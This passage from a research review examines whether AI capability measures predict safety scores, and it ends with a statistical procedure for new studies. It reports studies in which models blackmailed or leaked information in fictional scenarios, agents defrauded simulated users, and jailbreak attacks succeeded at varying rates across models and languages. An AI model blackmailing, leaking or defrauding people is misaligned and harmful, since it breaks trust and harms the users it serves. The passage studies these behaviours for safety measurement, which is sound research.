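Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well four of these measures predict benchmark scores, using 38 models with Arena ratings. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. They computed the first principal component without the benchmark they were predicting.

| Measure | Typical error, in points of benchmark score |
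|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 |
| Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The principal component had an advantage because it was built from the same kind of test it was predicting. The Arena rating was only 1.2 points worse, and Pimpale and colleagues call it a good proxy. This small gap agrees with the earlier estimate that refusals have little effect on ratings in a broad sample.

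A small prediction error doesn't rule out circularity, because the part of the rating that doesn't predict exam scores could still be related to safety.

| Proxy | Answers checked against fact | Effect of manner | Coverage | Room at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | Yes | Refusals count as errors | Models with results on every test | Until the tests saturate |
| Epoch AI's index | Mostly | Refusals count as errors | Most well-known models | Yes, as harder tests arrive |
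| Artificial Analysis index | Mostly | AI judges reward presentation | Most recent models | Yes |
| MMLU plus GPQA | Yes | Refusals count as errors | Most models a researcher can run | Little |
| Arena mathematics or code | By some voters | Style affects votes | Nearly all models | Yes |
| Training compute | Does not apply | None | Few recent proprietary models | Yes |

### Correlations without votes

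Like the July 2026 audit and *XL-SafetyBench*, *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares safety with capability scores that contain no votes. The study simulated financial fraud on a social network. The next table reverses signs where necessary, so that a positive correlation means more capable models were safer.

| Safe behaviour | Capability proxy | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
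|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | MMLU plus GPQA | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, more models | MMLU plus GPQA | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | MMLU plus GPQA | 41 | +0.34 | +0.03 to +0.60 |
| Not defrauding users | Tests in six fields | 17 | −0.53 | −0.80 to −0.06 |
| Resisting attacks in ten languages | Multilingual MMLU | 10 | +0.47 | Not given |

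None of these studies reports Arena scores for the same models, so they can't show how much using preference votes would have changed the results. They do show that the correlation between safety and capability can be positive or negative even when capability is measured without votes.

The first two rows come from fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The same exam composite correlated at +0.60 with success on τ²-bench, a customer-service test. Across the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differ by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. The evidence for this difference is much stronger than the evidence for the −0.44. In this group, models with better exam results tended to do better on the customer-service tasks but were, if anything, more likely to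 blackmail or leak.

The negative relation weakened when Wang and colleagues added 19 more models. The correlation among those 19 alone was +0.07. The change could be due to chance.

Refusals don't seem to explain the −0.44. The models refused between 0% and 60% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but after adjusting for exam scores, over-refusal correlated at only +0.11 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Even if *a* is −0.5, the earlier value for close rivals, switching to Arena scores would add a circular term of only about −0.05.

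Another result from the audit shows how misleading small samples can be. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of harmless records a model recognised as harmless was 0.85 among the first nine models, but 0.16 with 20 models. Fisher's method gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.97 for the first figure, which excludes the second. Such an interval accounts for chance in a random sample, but not for an unrepresentative set of models or for picking out the most striking of many correlations.

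A pooled correlation also depends on which developers' models are included. Higher exam scores went with less blackmail and leaking among OpenAI's eight models (+0.59) but with more among Alibaba's five Qwen models (−0.90), though both groups are tiny.

### Weak models that look safe

A better proxy for capability can't fix a safety score that incompetent models can do well on. In the fraud simulation, ten agents tried to cheat 100 ordinary users, all played by language models. The safety score was the share of users who kept their money, so a model could score well by being bad at fraud. The −0.53 in the table is calculated from the paper's scores for 17 models and settings.

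Refusals can't explain much of this correlation, because nearly all the models went along with the fraud. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 0.3% of the time, and only Llama 3.1 405B refused often. Many weak models tried and failed. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models never turned a private conversation into a payment, while DeepSeek-R1's agents defrauded 41% of the users. The result helps in judging how much damage a model could do, but not much in judging whether stronger models are more willing to cheat.

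*XL-SafetyBench* found something similar when it tested 27 smaller or more specialised national models with prompts designed to get harmful help. Only 8.0% of the attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French model, succeeded, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent.

The ten leading models rarely had this problem. Across 100 combinations of model and language, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47, shown as +0.47 in the table). Choi and colleagues then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to see whether a model that did unusually well on MMLU in a particular language was also unusually safe there. The correlation shrank to −0.03.

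Most of the original −0.47 therefore reflects differences between ten models and between ten languages, so the 100 data points make it look more precise than it is. Attacks succeeded 98.8% of the time against Mistral Large 3 and 2.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap that could come from the developers' approaches to safety as easily as from ability. Attack success also differs between languages for reasons other than ability. The models had almost the same MMLU scores in Korean and Turkish, but 52.8% of attacks succeeded in Korean and 39.1% in Turkish.

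The −0.03 doesn't prove that capability is irrelevant to safety. Subtracting the averages also removes the comparison most researchers care about, between strong and weak models. MMLU scores vary little between languages, so the remaining differences may be too small to reveal an effect.

### A procedure for new studies

A study that correlates capability with safety can guard against most of these problems:

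1. Fix the list of models before looking at the results, and use two capability proxies with different weaknesses. Knowledge exams and automatically checked agent tasks are a good pair.
2. Report the correlation with Arena ratings as well, both raw and style-controlled, using scores from the same day.
3. Give each model's refusal rate for harmful prompts, harmless prompts and the capability tests. Count incoherent replies and failed attempts at harm separately from refusals.
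4. Recalculate the correlation leaving out one developer at a time.
5. Show an interval for every correlation, preferably by resampling whole developers instead of single models.

Two proxies also allow a correction for random error. If safety has correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the proxies, both positive, and the proxies have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other, the correlation between safety and capability itself is about

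√(r₁ × r₂ / r₁₂)

If two capability proxies correlate with safety at 0.30 and 0.35, and with each other at 0.70, the estimated correlation between capability and safety is 0.39. The formula for this estimate assumes that the proxies' errors are unrelated to each other and to safety, so it can't correct for circularity.

In the fraud study, leaving out Anthropic's models changes the correlation from −0.53 to −0.48, and leaving out DeepSeek's changes it to −0.64. No single developer's models account for the negative sign, but with 17 data points the confidence interval is still wide.

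Circularity is a likely explanation if safety's correlation with Arena ratings is clearly lower than its correlations with both other proxies, and models that refuse more have lower ratings than their test results would predict. If all the proxies give similar correlations, votes probably make little difference.
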